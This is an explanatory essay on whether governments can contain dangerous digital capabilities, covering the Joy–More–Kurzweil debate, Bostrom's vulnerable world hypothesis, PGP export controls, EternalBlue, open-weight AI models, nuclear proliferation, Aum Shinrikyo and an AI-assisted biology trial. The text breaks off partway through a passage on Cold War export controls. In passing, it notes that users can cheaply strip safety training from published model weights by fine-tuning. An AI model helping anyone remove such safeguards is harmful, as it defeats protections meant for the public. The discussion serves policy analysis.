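# Can governments contain dangerous digital capabilities, and why might totalitarian states fail?

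## The question and the argument that containment is impossible

Governments have long tried to keep dangerous technologies away from people who would misuse them. They license explosives, guard enriched uranium and screen the staff of laboratories that handle deadly germs. Digital capabilities are harder to control this way because their main ingredient is often just a file, such as a program that breaks into other computers, a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model or the genetic sequence of a virus. Some writers have concluded that no government, however powerful, can stop such files from reaching someone who would use them to kill on a large scale or to wreck the systems a society depends on. Others think that governments can prevent this with some loss of privacy and freedom, or can at least delay it long enough to matter.

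### Capability, diffusion and containment

The key to a rented flat illustrates the problem. A *capability* is the practical power to bring about an effect, here opening the door. It requires information (the pattern of cuts along the blade), material (a blank key), equipment (a cutting machine) and a little skill. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first holders to others. A tenant can copy the key, a thief can take it, a former tenant can sell it, and a locksmith who has never seen it can work out the cuts from the lock. *Containment* means keeping the capability from people who would misuse it. The landlord can try to do this by stamping "do not duplicate" on the key or by choosing a design whose blanks only one manufacturer may sell.

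Both measures have limits. The manufacturer's monopoly rests on a patent, and once the patent expires anyone may make the blanks. The landlord therefore gains some years of *delay*, but not *prevention*, which would keep strangers out for good. Most key shops respect the stamp, which is *general compliance*, but a burglar needs only one shop that doesn't. *Complete prevention* would mean that nobody who is able and willing to do the harm gets through. A landlord with a hundred flats can tolerate general compliance and an occasional burglary, but with a weapon that could kill millions, one failure may be too many. Much of the dispute about containment arises because writers have different standards in mind.

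An *authoritarian* state suppresses opposition but leaves much of private life alone. A *totalitarian* state, such as Stalin's Soviet Union, accepts no limit on its authority and tries to supervise private life too. Claims about what total power can do concern totalitarian states, but most present-day evidence comes from authoritarian ones. If censors in an authoritarian country fail to keep something out, it doesn't follow that a totalitarian government would have failed too.

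### Where the dispute came from

Much of the modern argument goes back to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and at the time its chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) warned about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. He argued that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large-scale works. With the new technologies, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining, and he argued that they cannot be taken back once they are out. He also warned that the new technologies could replicate, so that a single machine or organism could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

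Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He had considered defensive shields but thought their side effects were at least as dangerous as the threats. His precedents were the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons and the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical arms. He acknowledged that relinquishment would be hard to verify. Because the new technologies are commercial and their civilian and military uses are hard to separate, inspectors would have to check compliance on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and people would lose privacy and freedom of action. If ideas can't be withdrawn once they are known, relinquishment has to happen before anyone discovers them. Joy accepted many of the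 reasons containment looks hopeless, but he still thought control was possible if it came soon enough.

The philosopher Max More answered within weeks, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute, which More helped found, promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. He wrote that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that promised cures, wealth and military advantage. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, even though it is terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. More argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful and power-hungry.

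More claims, only in a parenthesis, that relinquishment would in practice produce authoritarian control "while still failing to achieve its purpose". This is his boldest claim and the one most relevant to state power, but he left its defence to a separate response. The Extropy Institute essay argues at length that people will not agree to relinquishment. It does not argue that a government willing to force them would fail, which is a different claim and harder to establish.

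The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the danger but argued in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that his remedy was too broad. Kurzweil saw nanotechnology as the result of a general trend towards smaller devices, pursued by countless groups for different ends, so nobody could cancel it as they would a single project. He argued that a ban would push the work underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with "a monopoly on deadly expertise". He offered no historical case of a ban with that result, so the claim is best read as a prediction.

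Kurzweil did favour some control through "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment, or a design in which every replicator must fetch its instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators, computer-assisted police surveillance and technical defences like those that had kept computer viruses under control. Both he and More assume that determined people would continue despite a ban. Their argument depends heavily on how many would do so and how far they would get without universities, suppliers and open publication, but neither estimates this.

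Two decades later, the worry was revived by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. In *The coming wave*, he called the task of keeping control over powerful technologies "the containment problem". He defines containment broadly in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms for constraining technology. Boston, reviewing the book in *The Coming Wave*, lists what this requires as the ability to stop a use, to change the direction of research, or to deny access to bad actors. The impossibility argument applies only to denying access, and a government could fail at that and still have made the technology safer in other ways. Suleyman's own agenda includes using choke points in the supply of hardware to gain time. He also sees a danger in too much control, and describes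 the choice as one between unprecedented harms and overbearing surveillance.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

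That condition is roughly the world as it stands, and it has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves problems of coordination between states, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
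- **Diverse motives.** People and states want the wide range of things that humans recognisably want. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. By Bostrom's comparison, that is more than double the share of humanity that the two world wars and the Spanish flu killed together, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a week would fall far short of either threshold, and so would the loss of a single city.

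To show how the bar might nonetheless be reached, Bostrom imagines "easy nukes", a scenario in which physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Each attacker would destroy only one city, but there would plausibly be hundreds of attackers. The harder an attack is to carry out, the more destructive it must be to reach the bar. If a five-person team had to work for a year to make one small, bulky bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a germ whose single release kills billions, civilisation would probably end within a few years.

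Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He believes near-total surveillance could stop many such attacks, so he does not think containment is impossible.

### The five premises

Between them these writers supply the parts of an argument that none of them sets out in quite this form:

1. People can copy information, and nobody can recall the copies.
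2. The equipment and skill needed to use the information become cheap and common.
3. Somebody will want to cause mass harm.
4. No state can stop everyone who tries.
5. One success, or a few, is enough for disaster.

The conclusion is that disaster will happen sooner or later and no government can prevent it. Joy's essay already contains premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 resembles Bostrom's point about policing, but he describes a limit on the states that exist now, and the argument works only if the limit applies to any state that could exist.

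A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Let N be the number of people who have the capability, p the share of them who would try to use it for mass harm, and s the share of attempts that the state stops. The expected number of successful attacks is then

N × p × (1 − s)

Premises 1 and 2 make N large, premise 3 keeps p above zero, and premise 4 keeps s below one. Under premise 5, even a small result is disastrous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people have the capability and one in a million of them would use it. That makes ten attempts, and a police force that stops nine in ten still lets one through on average.

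Because the factors are multiplied together, the product is zero if any one of them is zero, so the argument needs every premise. Copying alone gives people knowledge but no weapon. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and no group other than a state is known to have had one. Cheap equipment is harmless if the one missing fact stays secret, or if a government can withdraw that fact from circulation after a leak. Universal capability would do no damage if nobody wanted to use it, or if the police stopped every attempt. Premise 5 has a different role, which is to make failures of policing catastrophic. Without it, those failures could be like the murders that states do not stop, which civilisation survives.

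Premise 3 is harder to weaken than the formula suggests. Halving the number of would-be attackers halves the expected number of attacks, but Bostrom thinks it would cut the risk of devastation by only something like 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows in advance whether causing devastation with a new technology would take one attacker, hundreds or many thousands. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six powers of ten, halving the supply of attackers covers only about 0.3 of one power, or 5 to 10 per cent of the range.

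The premises don't specify when equipment and skill will become common, which could take five years or fifty. Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that prevention eventually fails. The further claim that restriction is pointless needs its own defence. Bostrom himself thinks restriction can help "to buy a little time". In the first years after an invention, perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory could misuse it, and screening them more closely might lower the risk while others prepare more lasting protection. He adds that delay doesn't solve the problem if defences never catch up.

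Some critics of containment argue that total power would not fix the failure described in premise 4 and may worsen the problem in premise 3. They are answering the objection that existing states fail because laws and courts constrain them. Their reasoning starts from the difference between authority and ability, since a government that may search any house still has to know which one to search. In Bostrom's thought experiment, President Roosevelt bans all nuclear physics and the Supreme Court upholds the ban, but it fails because dismissed physicists guess the secret and foreign ones discover it for themselves. Even after cities have burned and the state has turned to informers, house raids and summary executions, the glass needed for the weapon remains scattered across the country. Because the example assumes that the materials are everywhere, it cannot show that total power would fail against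 a weapon with a scarce ingredient.

On premise 3, the claim is that harsh rule gives more people a grievance, and that some of them may come to want revenge on a scale they would not otherwise have considered. Under the formula, a crackdown that halves the share of attempts that get through gains nothing if it also doubles the number of people who try.

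## Why copied information cannot be recalled

According to premise 1, people can copy information and nobody can recall the copies. Copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so a thief can take it without the owner missing anything. If the police later destroy every copy but one, whoever holds that one can replace the rest. By contrast, a state that recovers 99 of 100 stolen kilograms of plutonium leaves the thieves with one, which is too little for a bomb and which they can't copy. Nuclear goods are also hard to move in secret, whereas a file crosses a border as ordinary internet traffic. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border.

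The chance of recalling a file falls quickly as copies multiply. Suppose a file exists in n copies and the state has the same independent chance, q, of finding and destroying each one. Its chance of destroying them all is qⁿ. If q is 99 per cent, that chance is 95 per cent for five copies, 37 per cent for a hundred, and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. In practice, the chances are neither equal nor independent. The people keenest to keep a file probably hide it best, which makes the state's task harder, while one raid on a server may find hundreds of copies at once. Still, recall looks realistic only while a few known people have the file.

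### Encryption and the export laws

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. The government feared that wider use of encryption abroad would stop the National Security Agency (NSA) from reading the foreign communications it intercepts. Longer keys are harder to guess, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. The State Department was generally more lenient with products that used 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tries a million keys a second can try them all in thirteen days. With 56-bit keys, the length in the American government's standard at the time, the same machine would need about 2,300 years.

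In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann gave two friends a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) that let ordinary people encrypt their email. One friend posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider accessible to political activists all over the world. The other posted it to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he had the Usenet posting marked "US only" because he thought the tag controlled where it went, but the tag was only advisory and had little effect. Volunteers from around the world adapted the program to other computers, and by September 1992 version 2.0 was out in about ten languages.

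US Customs took an interest only then. A three-year criminal investigation under the Arms Export Control Act followed. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) says he believes it made PGP more popular. In January 1996 his lawyer, Philip Dubois (1996), published *News Release*, which quoted a letter from federal prosecutors saying they would not charge Zimmermann over the Usenet posting. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have removed any copies of PGP from foreign computers.

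Officials also struggled to distinguish a program from a description of one. In 1994 they ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could leave the country freely, but the same programs on a diskette needed a licence. Anyone abroad could type or scan the pages into a computer, and volunteers in Europe later did this with PGP.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the encryption rules in court in February 1995. The following year Judge Marilyn Patel accepted that source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, counts as speech under the First Amendment. In August 1997 she found the rules unconstitutional, but suspended her order while the government appealed. The appeal court agreed with her in May 1999 by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) described the rules as a licensing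 scheme that people had to get through before publishing.

Bernstein's victory did not last. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew its opinion later in 1999 to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before it could. In 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein had no standing to continue, and no final judgment in his case struck the controls down.

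The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (January 2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad, generally after a technical review. Programmers could post free encryption source code online without a review if they emailed the government the code's web address. The government still required licences for many sales to foreign governments and kept its restrictions on seven states, including Iran and North Korea. But it no longer treated posting code publicly as knowingly exporting it to those states, even though anyone there could download it.

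The government had failed to keep strong encryption inside the country, but it had not expected to do so forever. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the controls were mainly meant to "delay the spread of strong cryptographic capabilities" and to let the government watch and influence commercial products. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would be able to intercept less in the long run.

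The controls had a mixed record even at delaying the spread of encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22 per cent more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used strong methods. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and a count of products doesn't measure how many people used them. The survey does show that encryption spread through development abroad as well as copying. Swiss researchers had developed IDEA, one of the strong methods, which PGP 2.0 used, so the Swiss would still have had it even if the government had recalled every American program.

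There is also evidence that the controls partly worked. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1996 government study which found that the rules may have discouraged American firms from adding better security to general-purpose software. They also describe the German firm Brokat, which grew by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape or Microsoft browsers. The controls had weakened those browsers, which left a gap in the market that Brokat could fill because it was outside American jurisdiction. As late as 2001 the U.S. Department of Commerce argued that controls "can be very effective" because a core group of firms supplied much of the world's cryptography. That is plausible for the software most people get by default, but the controls could do much less to stop someone who went looking for PGP.

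### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is a closer example than the PGP dispute of a state trying hard to keep a file to itself, because the American government never tried to take PGP away from Americans. The NSA had developed EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, and kept it secret. Someone obtained it, but how they did so is not publicly known. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing the agency's tools in August 2016 and published EternalBlue on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, but many organisations had not installed it.

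On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding a ransom. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that there were more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. In England, the National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of the health service's trusts and caused an estimated 19,000 appointments to be cancelled. On 27 June a second program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine and wrecked computers, leaving victims no workable way to recover their files. It used stolen passwords as well as EternalBlue, so the leaked exploit did not cause all of the damage.

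Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) cites a White House estimate that NotPetya caused more than 10 billion dollars in damage, and puts WannaCry's damage at 4 to 8 billion. Neither figure comes with a published calculation. The larger one is about 0.01 per cent of world output in 2017, far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. EternalBlue is good evidence that nobody can recall a leaked weapon, but it gives little support to premise 5, the claim that one success is enough for disaster.

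The American government attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military, and both countries denied it. If the attributions are right, two of America's adversaries used an American weapon within eleven weeks of its publication. The attacks also hit Russia and China. Russia's interior ministry said that WannaCry had infected about 1,000 of its computers, less than one per cent of the total. In China, the security company Qihoo 360 counted infections at more than 29,000 institutions, including universities and government offices, and petrol stations owned by the state company PetroChina could not take electronic payments. NotPetya later hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. Extensive powers over their own citizens did not protect these states from a file that another government had lost. An authoritarian state with better-maintained computers would have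 suffered less, however.

After the leak, the effective remedy was to patch Windows. Once an organisation had installed the update, no copy of EternalBlue worked against its computers. A government that can't recall a file may still be able to arrange a fix for the flaw it exploits, however many copies exist. But the owners of the vulnerable computers have to install the fix, and in this case two months was not enough time for all of them to do so.

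### Open-weight AI models

An AI model that can give dangerous advice has no such single flaw for others to repair, so its release is harder to make harmless. While a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can refuse requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights. It may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero note that users can remove such safeguards easily and cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own data. The company can publish a safer version later, but users can keep running the original.

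Information can become public without its owner intending it. In February 2023 Meta began offering the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. The following month researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA into a model called Alpaca. They soon took Alpaca offline because of safety concerns, but their instructions for recreating it stayed on the code-sharing site GitHub. Withdrawing the model achieved little, because anyone who had LLaMA and the instructions could make another Alpaca.

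The files that hold a model's weights are large, but not large enough to seriously hinder copying. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. Training a leading model may require 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, but only a few are needed to run the finished model. A government can therefore stop people training such a model by watching a limited number of large data centres, but to stop them using a released one it has to watch far smaller machines.

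Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also considers a model that nobody has published. Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be catastrophically dangerous, the government orders it to delete the weights, and the company says it has. Other states, which may be rivals, want proof. Barnett argues that nobody can yet provide it, and calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Ordinary training already creates many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save numerous versions along the way. Even tamper-proof training records would not prove that no copies remain, since someone might have extracted the weights through a side channel, by working out a chip's secrets from physical traces such as its power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Surveillance that starts after the danger is discovered may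 come too late.

The argument is about whether the company can prove that it destroyed every copy. If it did, the danger from that model is over, even though no rival can be sure of it. The problem of proof is unsolved but may be solvable. Engineers might build hardware that makes hidden copying much harder, although they would have to install it before training began. Barnett also accepts that authorities might stop the spread of weights that a developer had shared with only a limited group, but thinks it would be extremely difficult to confirm that they had succeeded.

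Barnett sees the inability to recall a file as a reason for governments to act early, not to give up. He recommends that they prevent the training of such models while few organisations have the necessary chips. Joy made much the same point about ideas.

### Having the file and being able to use it

A file is only one part of a capability, because somebody also has to run it, understand it well enough to direct it at a target, and keep it up to date. EternalBlue was most useful in the weeks before organisations updated their computers. A large AI model needs chips that most people do not own, which is why some governments try to control the sale of those chips. Making a virus from a genetic sequence requires a laboratory and someone who knows how to work in it.

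Still, some files supply part of the missing skill. Zimmermann reports that Robert Morris senior, a retired NSA official, told him in 2004 how the agency had reacted to PGP's appearance. It worried less about the program than about its source code, from which many people could learn to write strong encryption of their own. The story is second-hand and many years old, but the worry makes sense, because people can study working code as they would a textbook. They can learn more from an AI model than from source code, because they can ask it about whatever they don't understand.

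Suppression can also make a file rare without eliminating it. The clearest measurements come from copyright. In November 2014, British internet providers blocked 53 piracy websites under court orders. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), by Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang, compared internet users' behaviour before and after the blocks. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 90 per cent. Among affected users, total piracy fell by 22 per cent and visits to paid streaming services rose by 6 per cent. The same researchers found no rise in legal viewing after providers blocked a single large site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, apparently because people got pirated material elsewhere. Neither action removed any films from the internet, but the broader block made piracy inconvenient enough that many people did less of it.

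This is evidence of general compliance, and we can infer little from it about complete prevention. People who pirate films mostly want an evening's entertainment, which they could get legally for a few pounds a month. Someone planning mass murder has no legal substitute and would put up with far more inconvenience. But not all such people are competent. A would-be attacker who has to search obscure forums may download a fake, give up, or ask an undercover police officer for help. Blocking is probably more effective against careless and impulsive attackers than against patient ones.

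Premise 1 is therefore close to true once many strangers hold a file. None of these cases shows a government recovering every copy, though none shows a state using all its power to try. The premise is much weaker for a file held by only a few known people, and it does not apply to one that nobody has yet made. We also can't infer much from it about N, the number of people who have the capability. If ten million people download a file and only one in a thousand has the equipment and skill to do harm with it, N is ten thousand. A government that can't remove the file may still be able to keep N small.

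## Where physical inputs and skill still limit spread

To keep N small, a government has to control something people need to use the file, such as a material, a machine or a skill. Premise 2 is that these things become cheap and common. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario shows how governments would fare if this had already happened.

### A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In Bostrom's altered history, he also realises that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass are enough to make an atomic bomb. He first tries to keep the discovery quiet by persuading other physicists to stop publishing work that leads towards it. Most of them will carry on unless he explains why they should stop, but explaining would tell more people the secret. Whether or not he explains, physics keeps advancing until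 any inventive science student could work out how to make the bomb.

President Roosevelt next bans nuclear physics, and everyone learns from the ban that there is something to find. Even if none of the dismissed physicists guessed the secret, an opponent of the ban might publish it to prove the ban useless. Careless or resentful employees at the remaining government laboratories leak it, and spies carry it abroad.

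The remaining option is to control the ingredients, but no government could eliminate metal. It could ban glass and collect batteries and magnets, but scraps of glass would remain and some owners would hide their batteries first. Even the collapse of civilisation would only interrupt the danger, because survivors would remember the method and could use it again once they had relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

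In this story, secrecy fails because other people can have the same idea, and confiscation fails because the ingredients are in every house. Secrecy is also hard to maintain in reality. The Soviet Union tested a bomb only four years after the United States, and Bostrom notes that without its spies it would have needed just another year or two. But the ingredients of a real nuclear bomb are hard to get. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is the wrong isotope for a bomb, and plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so somebody has to build an enrichment plant or a reactor to get enough material. Police can therefore watch a limited number of industrial sites instead of searching every kitchen for glass.

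### The Nth Country Experiment

Governments have also tried to keep nuclear weapon designs secret. An experiment begun in 1964 at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, suggests that this secrecy gives little protection. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that presses the US government to release its records, has published the available material on the experiment.

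The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a bomb powerful enough to matter in a small country's foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for calculations, but had to avoid classified work. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

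By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had designed a plutonium bomb in enough detail for a machine shop to make it. It was too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. Dobson said that James Frank, one of the supervisors, told them afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design. These three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and unlike the wartime designers, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Still, many governments could hire three people as good. The three also only designed the bomb, so the experiment didn't test whether they could have built it, which takes practical skill in explosives and electronics.

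The three physicists also didn't have to find any plutonium. An appendix to their report puts the cost of a reactor and processing plants at $60 million, or roughly $600 million in today's money. The plants would have cost another $10 million a year to run and employed several hundred people. Three physicists could do the work that depended on information, but the rest needed a small industry, which is much harder to hide.

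### Why there are only nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Carl Robichaud, who helps to run a grant programme on nuclear risk, describes the secret study behind this warning. The study named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them. The other four never built any. After the Indian test the CIA listed ten countries that might follow, but only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired the bomb since, and nine countries have it today.

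Robichaud thinks the forecasters were wrong to assume that countries would build the bomb once they could. About two dozen countries keep some of the necessary capacity in reserve, and Pakistan and North Korea showed that even poor countries can succeed if they accept the sacrifices. Most governments decided that the bomb wasn't worth having. Some had a powerful ally to protect them, some had neighbours who promised not to build it either, and many came to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate. If he is right, the small number of nuclear states is weak evidence about whether a government can keep a technology from someone determined to get it.

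The case for denial looks better among the countries that kept trying. Iraq, Syria and Libya all ran secret nuclear programmes, and none of them got a bomb. Israeli aircraft destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and United Nations inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War. From 1974 the main exporting countries agreed to sell listed equipment only under international inspection. These measures also reduced demand, because a bomb is less attractive if it costs more and may provoke an air strike, so it is hard to separate the effect of denial from the effect of lower demand.

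The worst breach of these controls came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. While working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, he copied designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He then used the designs in Pakistan's weapons programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen and workshops in several countries. Libya also received drawings of a bomb. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its programme without producing any bomb material.

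The Khan affair supports premise 1, since the drawings were as easy to pass on as any other document. But Libya had the drawings, oil money and a willing supplier, and it still had no bomb. North Korea, another customer, does have bombs, although it made its first ones from plutonium produced in its own reactor. Scarce materials and export controls have therefore sometimes only delayed a determined state.

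The obvious reason terrorists have no nuclear weapons is that fissile material is scarce. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear weapons and failed. Aum bought land in Australia where it meant to look for uranium. Security guarantees and treaties don't sway a group that wants a catastrophe. Selden warned later in life that a technically skilled and well-funded group could make a bomb, and that risk is why governments guard existing fissile material.

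### Skill that instructions don't convey

Biological weapons have no equivalent of enriched uranium, because germs multiply and ordinary research laboratories have much of the equipment for handling them. Skill therefore matters more, and Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that lacked it.

Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that the cult should bring on the apocalypse. Its members were part of what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with cult members, some of them in prison, by a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had begun a doctorate in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly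 tried to release two biological agents over Tokyo and other targets, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts harmed nobody.

Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either agent, and would probably have failed at a later stage if it had. Its chief biologist knew about viruses but lacked the tacit knowledge, or practised skill, needed to work with bacteria. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. But Bleek also blames bungling, which a more careful group might avoid.

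The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 fit the same pattern. They were the only other known attempt of this kind by someone outside a government programme, and they killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, he already had the training that Aum's members lacked.

Lack of skill delayed the Aum cult by several years, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 left 13 dead and, according to Fox News, more than 6,000 injured. The Danzig study attributes this success to persistence: "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error." The authorities did not use the delay. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

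An AI system that could coach beginners might shorten such a delay. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received no instruction except safety training and a short course on using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had some of their usual safety filters switched off.

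Hong and colleagues had planned to judge the result by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. On growing cells, one of the three tasks, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks before they stopped.

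The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its planners had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough to worry a government.

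The internet group's results also bear on premise 2. More than half of these beginners managed to grow cells, which specialists had thought they would need a mentor to learn. One in fifteen completed all three central tasks in eight weeks with no AI and no teacher. If that rate held outside the trial, the need for skill would by itself reduce N a good deal, but not to near zero. The rate probably wouldn't hold, because the participants were given a laboratory and supplies, and they worked on separate, partly simplified tasks that they never had to combine. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and supplies, complete the full tasks and combine them, all without attracting attention.

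Later AI models may also give more help than these did. The trial began with the models of June 2025, and participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in August. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that involved assembling DNA. Many participants didn't know how to use them well, and 40 per cent never showed the AI a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. A model that monitored the work through a camera and corrected mistakes, or that controlled laboratory robots, could remove some of these obstacles. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case.

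### From CoCom to AI chips

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Nobody can copy them like files, and very few companies can make them. The United States and its allies spent most of the Cold War trying to keep such hardware from a rival.

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Computers joined the list in 1958. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, the Soviet Union evaded the embargo by smuggling, spying and routing goods through third countries. In the best-known breach, the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery. American analysts discovered in 1987 that Soviet submarines had new propellers that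 made them quieter and harder to track.

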